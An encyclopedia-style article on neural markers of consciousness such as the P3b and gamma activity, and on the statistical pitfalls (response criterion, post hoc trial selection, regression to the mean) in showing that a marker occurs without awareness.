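# Neural Markers of Consciousness That Also Occur Without Awareness

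## What a neural marker of consciousness is

A neural marker of consciousness is a measurable brain signal that researchers take as a sign that a person is conscious, or conscious of a particular thing. Doctors want such markers for patients who cannot speak or move after a brain injury. Psychologists want them because their main evidence that someone saw a picture is usually the person's own report. Candidates include the P3b, a slow electrical wave on the scalp; gamma activity, a fast rhythm of roughly 30 cycles per second and above; signals that travel back from later to earlier visual areas; activity in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead; a sudden amplification of activity, or "ignition"; and the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Experimenters have recorded many of these signals in people who reported seeing or hearing nothing, and some during sleep, anaesthesia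 or coma.

### State, content and access

*Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". The word can describe a person's overall state, which ranges from coma and deep sleep to full wakefulness, or it can mean that a person is conscious of something in particular, called a content. A driver who was not conscious of a red light was awake but lacked that content. A marker of state should distinguish a dreamless sleeper from a waking person, while a marker of content should distinguish trials on which a volunteer saw a word from trials on which the same volunteer, equally awake, missed it. The same signal may not do both. In most of this literature, "awareness" means consciousness of a stimulus, so it refers to content.

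Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, drew a second distinction, which has been harder to settle. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to taste something or to be in pain. Block doubts that anyone can define it without circularity, and points to it with synonyms and examples. Access consciousness, which neuroscientists usually call conscious access, means that a mental content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not consider speech necessary, since chimpanzees might have access consciousness without it.

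Block's example of experience without access is a pneumatic drill. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's account, you were hearing it all along and gained access to what you were hearing at noon. Dehaene and Changeux define conscious processing as something a person can report, which leaves little room for the unnoticed drill. The disagreement affects every marker. If Block is right, a signal that tracks access could be missing while experience is present, and an experiment that relies on reports would never reveal this.

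The modern search began with Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*. They assumed that at any moment some active processes in the brain correlate with consciousness and others do not, and asked how the neurons involved differ in location, type, connections and firing. They declined to define consciousness because they thought a premature definition would mislead, and chose vision as the easiest place to start.

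*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC): the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. "Jointly sufficient" means that the experience occurs when all of these mechanisms are at work. "Minimal" means that the set leaves out anything the experience could occur without. A marker need not be an NCC, since a signal could reliably accompany consciousness and still be a by-product, much as a rash can mark a disease without causing it. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022) object in *The No-Report Paradigm* that "jointly sufficient" already assumes that consciousness belongs to brain states alone, which excludes views on which it emerges from a person's interactions with their surroundings.

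### The contrastive method

Most candidate markers come from the contrastive method. Researchers present a stimulus that people perceive on some trials but not others, and treat any difference in brain activity between the two kinds of trial as a candidate marker.

In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2001), volunteers watched a continuous stream of random shapes and blank screens that included words shown for 29 milliseconds. The words were readable when blanks came before and after them, but shapes in those positions masked them. To isolate the response to a word, the experimenters subtracted the response to a stream with the word left out. In visibility tests, volunteers detected 90.2% of the unmasked words and 0.7% of the masked ones. When told that a hidden word was coming and given two choices, they picked the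 right one 52.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

The masked words still activated the left fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that responds to written words, though its response to visible words was about twelve times larger. Parietal and prefrontal areas responded detectably only to visible words. Visible words also produced a large late wave on the scalp, the P3 (the family that includes the P3b), which peaked at about 476 milliseconds and did not appear for masked words.

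A second experiment showed that the faint fusiform response carried information about the word. People classified a visible word faster when the same word had just appeared in masked form, even when the two were in different cases. The fusiform response to the visible word was also smaller. Activity in this area therefore cannot be enough for awareness of a word. The prefrontal and parietal activity and the P3 remained candidate markers.

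The markers held up in one experiment, but it had two weaknesses. The masks came in a different order in the two conditions, so the images shown differed as well as what people saw. Stockart and colleagues warn that such differences in mask timing can account for some of the difference in brain activity. The volunteers were also told to name each word silently, which they could do only with the words they saw, so comparing visible with masked words also meant comparing naming a word with not naming one.

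Masking, the technique in this experiment, makes a brief stimulus hard or impossible to see by showing another just before or after it. Three other methods recur in the literature:

- In the attentional blink, a person who has just spotted one target often misses a second that follows within a few tenths of a second.
- In continuous flash suppression, a stream of flashing shapes shown to one eye keeps an image in the other eye out of awareness.
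- In inattentional blindness, people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view; in the best-known demonstration, which Duman and colleagues recount, half of the viewers counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla costume.

The methods prevent awareness in different ways. Dehaene and Changeux call a stimulus subliminal if it is too weak to detect even with full attention, and preconscious if it is strong enough to see but attention is elsewhere. A word that someone misses in the attentional blink can drive the visual system normally for the first 200 milliseconds. A signal may therefore occur without awareness under one method and not under another, and failing to find it with masked words is weak evidence that distracted viewers lack it too. Many laboratories now prefer stimuli near the threshold of visibility, which stay physically identical across trials, and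 sort the trials by the observer's own answers. This approach depends on how reliable those answers are.

The differences a study can detect also depend on its instrument. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain in good spatial detail, but its time resolution is only seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp millisecond by millisecond, and the average voltage change after a stimulus is called the event-related potential. EEG locates activity poorly because different arrangements of active cortex can produce the same pattern on the scalp. Intracranial recording uses electrodes on or inside the brains of patients, usually people awaiting epilepsy surgery. Stockart and colleagues put its signal-to-noise ratio at ten to a hundred times that of scalp EEG, but surgeons place the electrodes where they suspect seizures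 begin, so coverage differs from patient to patient. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) compared responses to masked and visible words in ten such patients.

### The theories behind the markers

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 theoretical approaches to consciousness. Most of the proposed markers are based on four theories, which their own proponents describe in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues).

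Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. This network spans prefrontal, parietal and other areas. The theory's markers of consciousness are ignition, the P3b, late gamma activity and synchrony between distant areas.

According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the fast sweep of signals up through the visual areas is unconscious, even when it identifies a face. Lamme proposes that conscious sensation arises when those areas exchange signals in both directions, whether or not the person attends to the stimulus or can report it. The marker is therefore feedback within the visual cortex. The visual awareness negativity, a negative scalp voltage over the back of the head around 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, also fits this theory.

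According to higher-order theories, a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents that perception, for instance by tracking how reliable it is. Proponents of these theories look for markers of consciousness in prefrontal and parietal areas.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. The theory implies that a conscious brain must act as a single whole while having many distinct states available. Researchers try to measure both properties at once through the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. On this theory, neurons must be able to affect one another but need not be firing, so markers that register only activity are at best indirect.

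Researchers linked gamma activity to consciousness before it became part of workspace theory. Crick and Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons firing together at 40 to 70 cycles per second bind the features of an object into one visual experience.

### Before and after an experience

A signal that differs between seen and unseen trials may reflect a prerequisite or a consequence of the experience rather than the experience itself. If a volunteer's attention drifts on a third of the trials, and those are mostly the trials on which the volunteer misses a faint shape, any signal that reflects attention will differ between seen and unseen trials. Arousal and expectation raise the same problem. Someone who has seen the shape also judges it, holds the answer in memory and prepares to press a button, and each of these produces its own brain activity. Late markers, especially the P3b, are the most open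 to the objection that they reflect these later processes.

No-report paradigms are meant to remove the consequences of awareness. Experimenters infer what people perceive without asking them to report it during the critical trials. Stockart and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so. The first uses inattentional blindness. Volunteers perform a task at the centre of a screen while unannounced shapes appear around it. They then learn about the shapes and repeat the task, now noticing the shapes but not needing them. In the last phase, the task is about the shapes. The difference between the first two phases reflects awareness without report, and the difference between the last two reflects the task. The second method infers perception from involuntary eye movements while people watch passively. The third varies the strength of the stimulus, assuming that people see strong stimuli more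 often, and compares the result with a version that includes reports, because strength itself changes brain activity.

If a difference between seen and unseen stimuli appears when people report what they see and disappears when they don't, researchers usually attribute it to processes that follow perception. That inference rests on a null result, and Stockart and colleagues note that scalp EEG and fMRI can miss a signal that is brief or confined to a few neurons. Duman and colleagues add that people with nothing to do drift into daydreaming, so a no-report condition may record disengagement from the stimulus as well as perception without report. Removing the report also doesn't stop people from thinking about what they see. The most useful experiments test the same stimuli with and without report, but they still don't separate out the prerequisites of awareness, which researchers have done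 much less to isolate.

### The counterexample test

If a signal is sufficient for consciousness, consciousness must occur wherever the signal does. A single demonstrably unconscious case with the signal present would refute the claim of sufficiency. Researchers test for such cases less often than they should. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth report that only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory.

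A counterexample to a proposed marker must show the same signal when a person really was unconscious, or really was unaware of the stimulus on a given trial. The P3b has a close relative, the P3a, which arrives at a similar time but lies further forward on the scalp and is known to occur without awareness. Different sources can also produce the same scalp pattern, so a wave that looks like a P3b in an unconscious patient might have another origin. The neural mechanism behind the P3b could then still be sufficient for consciousness, but the wave would be a poor marker because a doctor could not tell the two apart from the recording.

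A marker can also fail by being absent in someone who is conscious. If a patient can hold a conversation but shows no P3b, then the P3b is not necessary for consciousness, though it may still be sufficient. A signal that was absent in half of all conscious patients but never appeared in an unconscious one would still be useful, because its presence would show that a patient was conscious. Critics of a marker often present this failure together with the signal's appearance without consciousness, although the two require different evidence.

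In 2016, Christof Koch, Marcello Massimini, Melanie Boly and Tononi listed cases of both kinds and concluded that hopes of finding a signature of consciousness in gamma activity or the P3b had proved illusory. Their cases need weighing one at a time, keeping in mind that Tononi and Boly are proponents of integrated information theory, a rival to the workspace account, and that the review favoured the complexity measure inspired by that theory.

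Workspace theorists dispute the verdict, at least for the P3b. In the same year, Naccache, Marti and colleagues (2016), in *Why the P3b is still a plausible correlate of conscious access?*, answered an experiment that had reported a P3b to masked words. They doubted that the wave was a P3b, and argued that if it was, volunteers who knew about the hidden words might have become conscious of some after-effect of the unconscious processing. They added that their theory had always allowed masked stimuli to activate the workspace briefly and weakly. This last reply changes the marker from the presence of the signal to a signal of a certain size and duration. The counterexample test can apply to that marker only if its defenders specify the size and duration beforehand.

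## How experimenters decide that a stimulus was not consciously perceived

Experimenters cannot directly observe that a volunteer failed to see a word, so they infer it from what the volunteer says or how the volunteer does on a test. A finding that a brain signal occurs without awareness is strong evidence against that signal as a marker of consciousness only if the inference is sound. Psychologists have argued since the 1880s about how to make this inference.

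### Reports and tests

Subjective measures rely on people's accounts of their experience. The simplest is a yes-or-no question about whether they saw the stimulus. Many laboratories prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), which Ramsøy and Overgaard introduced in 2004 with labels based on the words volunteers had used for faint stimuli. Its four steps are "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". On a subjective measure, a stimulus counts as unseen if the volunteer reports no experience of it.

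Objective measures are tasks with right and wrong answers, such as deciding whether a line tilted left or right. Volunteers must answer even if they feel they are guessing, and the stimulus counts as unseen if they do no better than chance.

The two kinds of measure often give different results. *New methods, old questions* (2025) describes an 1884 experiment in which Peirce and Jastrow had participants compare finger pressures and rate their experience from 0 to 3. Participants picked the right answer more often than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference.

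Blindsight is the best-known case in which subjective and objective measures of awareness disagree. Mudrik and Deouell (2022), in *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness*, define it as blindness caused by damage to the primary visual cortex in which patients can still detect or discriminate features of things in the blind part of their visual field. A patient may insist that nothing appeared, yet guess the object's features better than chance. This patient is unaware of the object by the subjective measure but aware of it by the objective measure.

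Many researchers take the accurate guesses of blindsight patients as evidence of unconscious perception. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, describes the alternative that these patients have a weak, degraded experience and are cautious about calling it seeing. Phillips adds that the same mismatch between guesses and reports occurs in healthy people under masking, continuous flash suppression, the attentional blink and inattentional blindness. Researchers use these methods to look for markers without awareness, so the dispute about blindsight also applies to their results.

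Charles Eriksen argued in 1960 that a person's report of not seeing a stimulus may reveal how cautious they are but little about what they experienced. Many researchers then accepted only chance performance as evidence of unawareness, though they did not always apply this standard strictly. In 1983, for example, Marcel counted participants as unaware if their accuracy was below 60% on a task where guessing would give 50%. Cheesman and Merikle could not replicate his findings when they used a stricter cut-off.

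Requiring chance performance has its own problems. *Studying unconscious processing*, a joint statement by 32 researchers (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues), describes several of them. A stimulus weak enough that nobody can guess it above chance may be too weak to produce any measurable response. Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026) adjusted emotional faces for each volunteer until detection fell to chance, and the faces no longer changed skin conductance, heart rate or facial expression (*Remaking "The Unconscious" Paradigm, Act I*). People may also guess correctly because of unconscious processing, in which case the standard excludes the cases researchers are looking for.

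An objective test can also miss awareness. Tired volunteers may score at chance at the end of a session on stimuli they noticed earlier. A test can require more information than the brain response does. For example, someone who glimpsed a pair of eyes might be unable to say whether the face was male or female.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people detect a stimulus and how readily they say they saw it. It assumes that every trial produces an internal signal whose strength varies randomly, including trials without a stimulus, which are called noise trials. Signals on noise trials are weaker on average, but some are stronger than some of the signals a stimulus produces. The observer answers "seen" whenever the signal exceeds a response criterion. Answering "seen" when there was a stimulus is a hit, and answering "seen" on a noise trial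 is a false alarm.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Experimenters estimate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means people answer "seen" as often to blanks as to stimuli. The measure of the criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is zero for a neutral observer, positive for a conservative one, who seldom answers "seen", and negative for a liberal one.

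Suppose that noise trials have an average signal of 0 and stimulus trials an average of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Two observers receive identical signals, but one answers "seen" only when the signal is above 2.0, and the other when it is above 1.0.

| | Criterion at 2.0 | Criterion at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 31% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average signal on "unseen" stimulus trials | 0.99 | 0.36 |
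| Average signal on "seen" stimulus trials | 2.64 | 2.01 |

The averages come from the formula for a normal distribution cut in two at the criterion. If a is the criterion minus 1.5, the unseen trials average 1.5 − φ(a)/Φ(a) and the seen trials average 1.5 + φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a and Φ(a) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of a. For a criterion of 2.0, the unseen trials average 1.5 − 0.352/0.691, or 0.99.

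An experimenter who treated these averages as brain responses would conclude that unconscious processing was almost three times as strong in the cautious observer, even though the stimulus and its effect on the brain are the same in both. The averages differ because the cautious observer calls trials with signals between 1.0 and 2.0 unseen, while the other observer calls them seen. These signals are stronger than those in the other unseen trials and weaker than those in the other seen trials, so moving them from "seen" to "unseen" raises both averages.

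The example has only one graded signal and a cut-off, with no separate unconscious process, yet the average signal is higher on unseen stimulus trials than on noise trials in both columns. Any marker that grows with the signal will therefore appear to some degree on trials that people call unseen, and we cannot tell from the average whether people had a faint experience on those trials.

The gap between seen and unseen trials is the same in both columns, 1.65, because the two criteria are equally far from the stimulus average. With a criterion of 3.0, the gap would be 2.08. So the contrast researchers use to find markers also depends on the criterion, though less than the unseen average does.

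### Moving the criterion on purpose

Sorting trials by the observer's own answers is called post hoc sorting. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sorting distorts real recordings in the way the theory predicts. They recorded EEG while volunteers watched a rapid stream of line textures. At one point in each fixed sequence, the texture could contain a square made of lines at right angles to the background. The square appeared in three out of four sequences, for 40 milliseconds in one experiment and 30 in the other.

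The experimenters used small penalties to shift the criterion. In the first experiment, 16 volunteers pressed a button when they saw a square. In some blocks, they heard an unpleasant tone after each miss and were told that it cost them €0.03, which encouraged them to answer "seen" freely. In other blocks, the tone followed each false alarm and they were told that it cost them €0.10, which encouraged caution. In the second experiment, which had data from 26 people, volunteers rated each sequence on the PAS. In one session, they lost €0.01 each time they rated a square "no experience", and in the other, they lost €0.01 each time they gave a higher rating when there was no square. The instructions told them to report only what they experienced, whatever the feedback.

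Volunteers shifted their criterion (c) strongly in both experiments. With button presses, c was −0.30 under the liberal scheme and 0.73 under the conservative one, while sensitivity (d′) changed only from 2.12 to 2.39. With the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), c went from −0.59 to 0.60 and d′ from 1.29 to 1.59. The penalties changed how often volunteers used each step of the scale, including "no experience".

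Fahrenfort and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two kinds of recording apart, to distinguish sequences with a square from those without. They used electrodes over the back of the head and tested each volunteer with classifiers trained on other people. Performance peaked at 137, 266 and 430 milliseconds after the square. When they sorted the trials by the volunteers' answers, the classifiers did better under the conservative criterion at the two later peaks but not at 137 milliseconds. This later part of the response overlaps in time with the P3b. Without sorting, the advantage disappeared, so the conservative criterion had not simply strengthened the brain's response to the square.

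With button presses, the effect appeared on unseen trials, but with the PAS it appeared mainly on trials rated above "no experience". Fahrenfort and colleagues attribute this difference to sensitivity, which was higher in the button-press experiment. In their simulations, the same criterion shift affects mostly unseen trials when sensitivity is high and mostly seen trials when it is low. The published averages fit this explanation only loosely. According to these averages, both criteria were below the average signal on square trials in both experiments, and in that case the model predicts a larger change on unseen trials. Researchers can't easily correct for a criterion shift if they don't know how it will affect their data.

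Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, defended the PAS, which Overgaard had helped to create. They argued that careful users had never treated it as immune to criterion effects, and that an imperfect measure can still be useful, as imperfect diagnostic tests are. They also objected to the instruction "Only press 0 if you are 100% convinced that no square appeared" because it asks people how certain they are, not what they experienced. They added that punishment can distort almost any psychological test. For example, if experimenters fined people for every extraverted answer on a personality questionnaire, the results would show only the effect of the fines.

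In *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) replied that the volunteers repeatedly saw the standard PAS labels, and that one sentence would not have changed the outcome. Their feedback was truthful and left accuracy nearly constant. Similar criterion shifts occur without any penalty when experimenters change how often the stimulus appears, and experiments suggest that those shifts leave experience unchanged. They also noted that researchers do interpret "no experience" literally, for instance when they claim to have found unconscious working memory.

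Sandberg and Overgaard are right that the experiments don't reveal how far the criterion drifts when people use the PAS in the ordinary way. Fahrenfort and colleagues called their own design a caricature of normal practice. But Sandberg and Overgaard's main reassurance, that the size of an effect seldom matters, applies to studies that test only whether clearer and fainter experiences differ in the brain. Size does matter when measuring how strong a marker is without awareness. It also matters if, as some workspace theorists suggest, masked stimuli can activate the workspace briefly and weakly.

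### Selecting the unaware after the fact

Selecting participants by their awareness scores can bias the results even if everyone's response criterion stays the same, because every awareness test has some measurement error. When a group scores above chance on average and the experimenter keeps only the people who scored at or below chance, some of those people are unaware, and others are partly aware but were unlucky on the test. If the brain signal grows with awareness, the partly aware people will raise the average signal in the "unaware" group.

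Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, demonstrated this with 200 simulated volunteers. Each had an awareness score and a performance score, such as a priming effect (the influence of one stimulus on the response to a later one). The two scores correlated at 0.28, and performance averaged 101, where zero meant no effect. Shanks then selected the volunteers with awareness scores of zero or less, as an experimenter would. Their performance still averaged 64 (95% confidence interval 43 to 85), which by the usual logic would prove unconscious processing.

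The cause is regression to the mean. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the expected score on one measure is the correlation r multiplied by the score on the other:

expected z(performance) = r × z(awareness)

The quarter of simulated volunteers with the lowest awareness scores were about 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness. With a correlation of 0.28, the formula gives an expected performance only 0.36 standard deviations below average, and in the simulation it was 0.34 below. The weaker the correlation, the closer the selected group's performance is to the overall average. Selecting trials by a rating has the same problem, because a single rating also contains error.

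Short awareness tests can also miss awareness that exists. Shanks describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on implicit learning, none of which had found significant awareness. The pooled results showed a small but reliable amount of it. The tests had an average statistical power of about 0.2, so they had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting awareness when it was present.

In 2022 Sascha Meyen and colleagues developed a related objection to experiments in which people score near chance on an awareness test but show a clear priming effect. *Number processing outside awareness?* explains that researchers tend to infer from this pattern that the hidden stimulus influenced people more than they could consciously report. This inference can fail because both results may reflect the same sensitivity.

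An awareness test with too few trials can miss a sensitivity that a longer processing task detects. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the awareness test averaged about 82 trials and the measure of processing about 335. Suppose that 20 volunteers have a d′ of 0.1 in both tasks. In the awareness test they will be correct 52% of the time, which is about 1.6 standard errors above chance and not significant. In a priming task with 335 trials, the same d′ produces an effect about four standard errors from zero, if all trials are treated as independent. The same problem arises when researchers average a brain signal over hundreds of trials but test awareness on a few dozen. In the 2001 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, the 52.9% accuracy for masked words corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15. The true value may well be zero, but finding out would require a long enough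 test.

Experimenters can compare priming and awareness directly by putting both on one scale. For response times, they can divide the responses into fast and slow halves and calculate d′ from how well speed predicts the type of trial. Several studies that did this found no difference between priming and awareness. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, object that halving the data discards information and could hide a real difference, and they prefer to calculate d′ from the full distributions. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, six volunteers trained extensively on the awareness task and returned for multiple sessions. Three of them showed more priming than awareness at short intervals between the hidden stimulus and the mask. This result supports unconscious priming only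 if the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the priming task.

### What 32 researchers agreed on

The 32 authors of the joint statement held three meetings and voted on proposals, keeping those that at least two thirds of them supported. Schmidt and colleagues list the results:

| Recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Use both subjective and objective measures | 94% |
| For the objective measure, use a forced choice about the feature of interest | 91% |
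| For the subjective measure, prefer the PAS | 78% |
| Collect all measures on every trial | 94% |
| Include catch trials without the stimulus or feature | 91% |
| Make both the processing and awareness measures precise enough | 100% |
| Do not count "brief glimpse" as unaware | 85% |
| Examine the effect of misclassified people or trials | 97% |
| Define "unconscious processing" precisely | 100% |
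| Justify the measures and state how conclusions depend on them | 97% |

The feature of interest is the property that the brain response is supposed to reflect. If experimenters claim that the brain distinguishes fearful from neutral faces without awareness, they should ask participants whether each face was fearful or neutral. Catch trials provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′ for detection.

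The Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS) had the least support. Some members of the group opposed it because it does not solve the criterion problem, and others doubted that it measures consciousness at all. The dispute about the "brief glimpse" rating is partly about wording, since "I saw something but have no idea what it was" describes a different experience from "I vaguely saw something". Someone who saw a flash but not the face in it may have been unaware of the feature of interest.

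The group left nine issues open, including whether to use stimuli near the threshold or well below it, whether to mix in clearly visible stimuli to keep people motivated, and whether researchers must show that the brain response is larger than the awareness effect. Several of these issues involve the question, raised by blindsight, of whether correct guesses are conscious when people deny seeing the stimulus. Stockart and colleagues know of no definitive way to decide this. They recommend that researchers report the mismatch and explain which theory guides their interpretation.

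### The objection to sorting trials at all

Schmidt and colleagues accept many of the joint statement's recommendations but reject selecting trials with the lowest visibility rating, which they say the statement condones. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is a property of a whole set of trials under one condition. A "no experience" rating on a single trial indicates that the signal fell below the observer's criterion. Even a highly sensitive observer will sometimes receive an ambiguous signal, so low ratings can occur at any level of sensitivity.

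In one experiment, volunteers identified a masked shape and rated its visibility on the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS). They were correct on 68.8% of all trials (d′ of about 0.98), but on 59.0% of trials with the lowest visibility rating (d′ of about 0.46). This comparison suggests that the lower figure results from selecting trials by their rating, in a condition where people could often tell the shapes apart.

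This argument is strongest against researchers who take the 59% as the volunteers' true sensitivity on unseen trials. It is weaker against the claim that people see a shape on one trial and miss it on the next, because that claim is about individual trials and d′ cannot confirm or refute it. The rating might capture a real difference in experience, but it would be the only evidence of that difference, and it would have all the weaknesses of the criterion.

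Schmidt and colleagues also oppose collecting every measure on every trial. This is meant to measure awareness at the right moment, but in the same experiment it changed the process under study. Volunteers did three tasks separately and then all together. Doing all three at once slowed their responses to the visible target by about 160 milliseconds and reversed the pattern of priming. As the interval between the hidden and visible shapes lengthened, priming grew when people did the tasks separately but shrank when they did them together.

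An alternative is to look for a double dissociation, in which one change to the experiment reduces awareness while increasing processing, or the reverse. With some masks, lengthening the interval between a shape and its mask makes the shape harder to identify but increases its priming effect. Conscious perception of the shape alone can't easily explain this, so researchers don't need to show that anyone was completely unaware of it. A brain signal that grew while visibility fell would be a poor marker of awareness. Stockart and colleagues object that a single process can sometimes produce a double dissociation, and that researchers have so far found them mainly with simple stimuli.

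### Whether better methods would settle the matter

Phillips expects only modest progress even if every laboratory followed the joint recommendations. Researchers would know more precisely how often people guess correctly while denying that they saw anything, but they would still disagree about whether the guesses relied on conscious perception. Catch trials let researchers separate sensitivity from criterion, but they must still decide how each relates to experience.

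Critics of unconscious perception say that a blindsight patient's experience falls below a conservative criterion for reporting it. Defenders reply that the criterion is perceptual, so a signal below it produces no experience. Both sides can accept the same hit rates and d′. Phillips also raises the dispute over whether contents that people cannot report may still be conscious, which reports and tests seem unable to resolve. Phillips recommends more work on the foundations of the field.

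Stockart and colleagues are more hopeful that researchers with different theories can use the same data, provided experimenters collect both kinds of measure and state their assumptions. Phillips's argument is strongest when people deny seeing a stimulus but can still guess what it was. There is less to dispute when people report seeing nothing and a long, precise test also finds a d′ close to zero. This is good evidence that they lacked conscious access to the stimulus, which is enough to test a marker of access. Someone who thinks experience can occur without access would still not be convinced that they had no experience of the stimulus.

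### Checking a claim of a marker without awareness

These questions apply to any report that a marker occurred without awareness of a stimulus:

- Did people deny seeing the stimulus, fail to guess it, or both?
- Did the awareness test ask about the feature that the brain signal is supposed to reflect?
- Were there catch trials, and do the published hit and false-alarm rates allow readers to calculate d′ and c?
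- Was the awareness test long enough to detect a sensitivity as small as the one the brain signal implies?
- Did the experimenters select people or trials after seeing their awareness scores, and if so, did they account for regression to the mean?
- Could the signal on unseen trials come from trials that fell just short of the observer's criterion?
- Would the conclusion change for a reader who counts correct guesses as a sign of awareness?

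## The P3b wave

The P3b is a slow positive voltage that appears on the scalp roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after certain stimuli and is strongest over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. Dembski, Koch and Pitts (2021), in *Perceptual awareness negativity*, write that many researchers consider it the most reliable correlate of consciousness, although they themselves reject it in favour of an earlier signal.

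### The oddball task

Researchers usually produce a P3b with an oddball task. A volunteer hears a long series of tones, most low and perhaps one in five high, and counts the high ones. The high tones evoke the wave, and the low ones evoke little or none of it. The researchers subtract the event-related potential for the low tones from the one for the high tones. Pictures, words and touches also work. According to *A concise overview of using the P300 component of the event-related potential* (2026), any stimuli will do as long as people can tell them apart immediately.

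The wave grows as the counted stimulus becomes rarer, and it also depends on the task. If the volunteer counts flashes of light while the same tones play, the high tones evoke little or no P3b, although they are just as rare and audible. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this pattern. The P3b may reflect the storage of an item in working memory, the sorting of a stimulus into a category, the link between a stimulus and a response, or a change in what the person expects. Another proposal is that it reflects conscious perception, which is hard to separate from these other processes.

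The P3a belongs to the same family of waves as the P3b (the P3, or P300), but it is more frontal and tends to arrive earlier. It reflects the involuntary capture of attention, as when a door slams during the run of tones, and is not a useful marker of consciousness because it also occurs in unconscious people. The two waves overlap in time, so researchers tell them apart largely by their position on the scalp.

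### Why the P3b became a leading candidate

Much of the early evidence came from the attentional blink. In 1998, Edward Vogel, Steven Luck and Kimron Shapiro measured several brain waves evoked by a second target, shown at the interval after a first target when people tend to miss it. The early visual waves and the N400 were intact, but the P3 disappeared. The N400 is larger when a word does not fit its context, so its presence means that the brain had processed the meaning of words people could not report. The researchers concluded that the blink affects a stage after perception, when an item enters working memory.

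In 2005, Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene compared trials on which people saw the second target, a word, with trials on which they missed it. The brain's responses were the same at first and diverged at about 270 milliseconds. Several later waves, including the P3b, occurred only when people saw the word.

Masking gave a similar result. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007), the mask followed the target by 50 milliseconds, an interval at which people saw the target on some trials and missed it on others. Nine volunteers gave enough answers of both kinds for a comparison. Activity was identical on seen and unseen trials until about 300 milliseconds, when it became more positive on seen trials. Only the P3 wave differed significantly.

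These findings suited global neuronal workspace theory. The P3b occurs late enough to follow the unconscious stages of perception, and it looks much the same for sights, sounds and touches, as expected of a signal of general access. The theory's proponents interpret it as the scalp trace of ignition.

The same comparisons fit the view of Vogel and colleagues that the wave reflects working memory, since people can store only what they have noticed. *The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence* (2019) gives another reason for caution, because it found that the wave varies with confidence as well as awareness. The P3 averaged 9.32 microvolts (millionths of a volt) on aware trials and 6.69 on unaware ones. On aware trials, it was larger when volunteers were highly confident (10.09) than when they were only slightly confident (8.55). The voltage on unaware trials doesn't demonstrate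 that an unseen stimulus produces a P3b, because deciding to answer "unseen" may also produce a late positive voltage.

### Hidden words at the University of Michigan

The best-known evidence for a P3b without awareness comes from Silverstein, Snodgrass and colleagues (2015), who ran an oddball task with words that volunteers could not detect in *P3b, consciousness, and complex unconscious processing*. Each trial showed the word LEFT or RIGHT for 7 milliseconds before a longer mask, according to Science and Nonduality's *Study Challenges Theory of Consciousness*. For some volunteers, LEFT appeared on 80% of trials and RIGHT on 20%. The proportions were reversed for the others, so a difference in the shape or length of the two words could not explain a difference between rare and frequent ones.

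The volunteers' only task was to pay attention. The experimenters told them that the sequence contained a hidden word they would not see, and that earlier data suggested their brains would respond to it, but only if they kept paying attention. Three electrodes along the midline of the head recorded the response, at the front (Fz), at the crown (Cz) and over the parietal cortex (Pz).

Silverstein and colleagues found that rare words evoked a larger P3b than frequent words, followed by a long slow wave. The difference was greatest at the parietal electrode, as is typical of a P3b. Volunteers said they had not consciously perceived the words, and they did no better than chance in a detection test after the main experiment. The researchers also used principal component analysis, a method that divides a recording into parts that rise and fall together, and found both a P3a and a P3b. They concluded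 that the P3b is not a neural correlate of consciousness.

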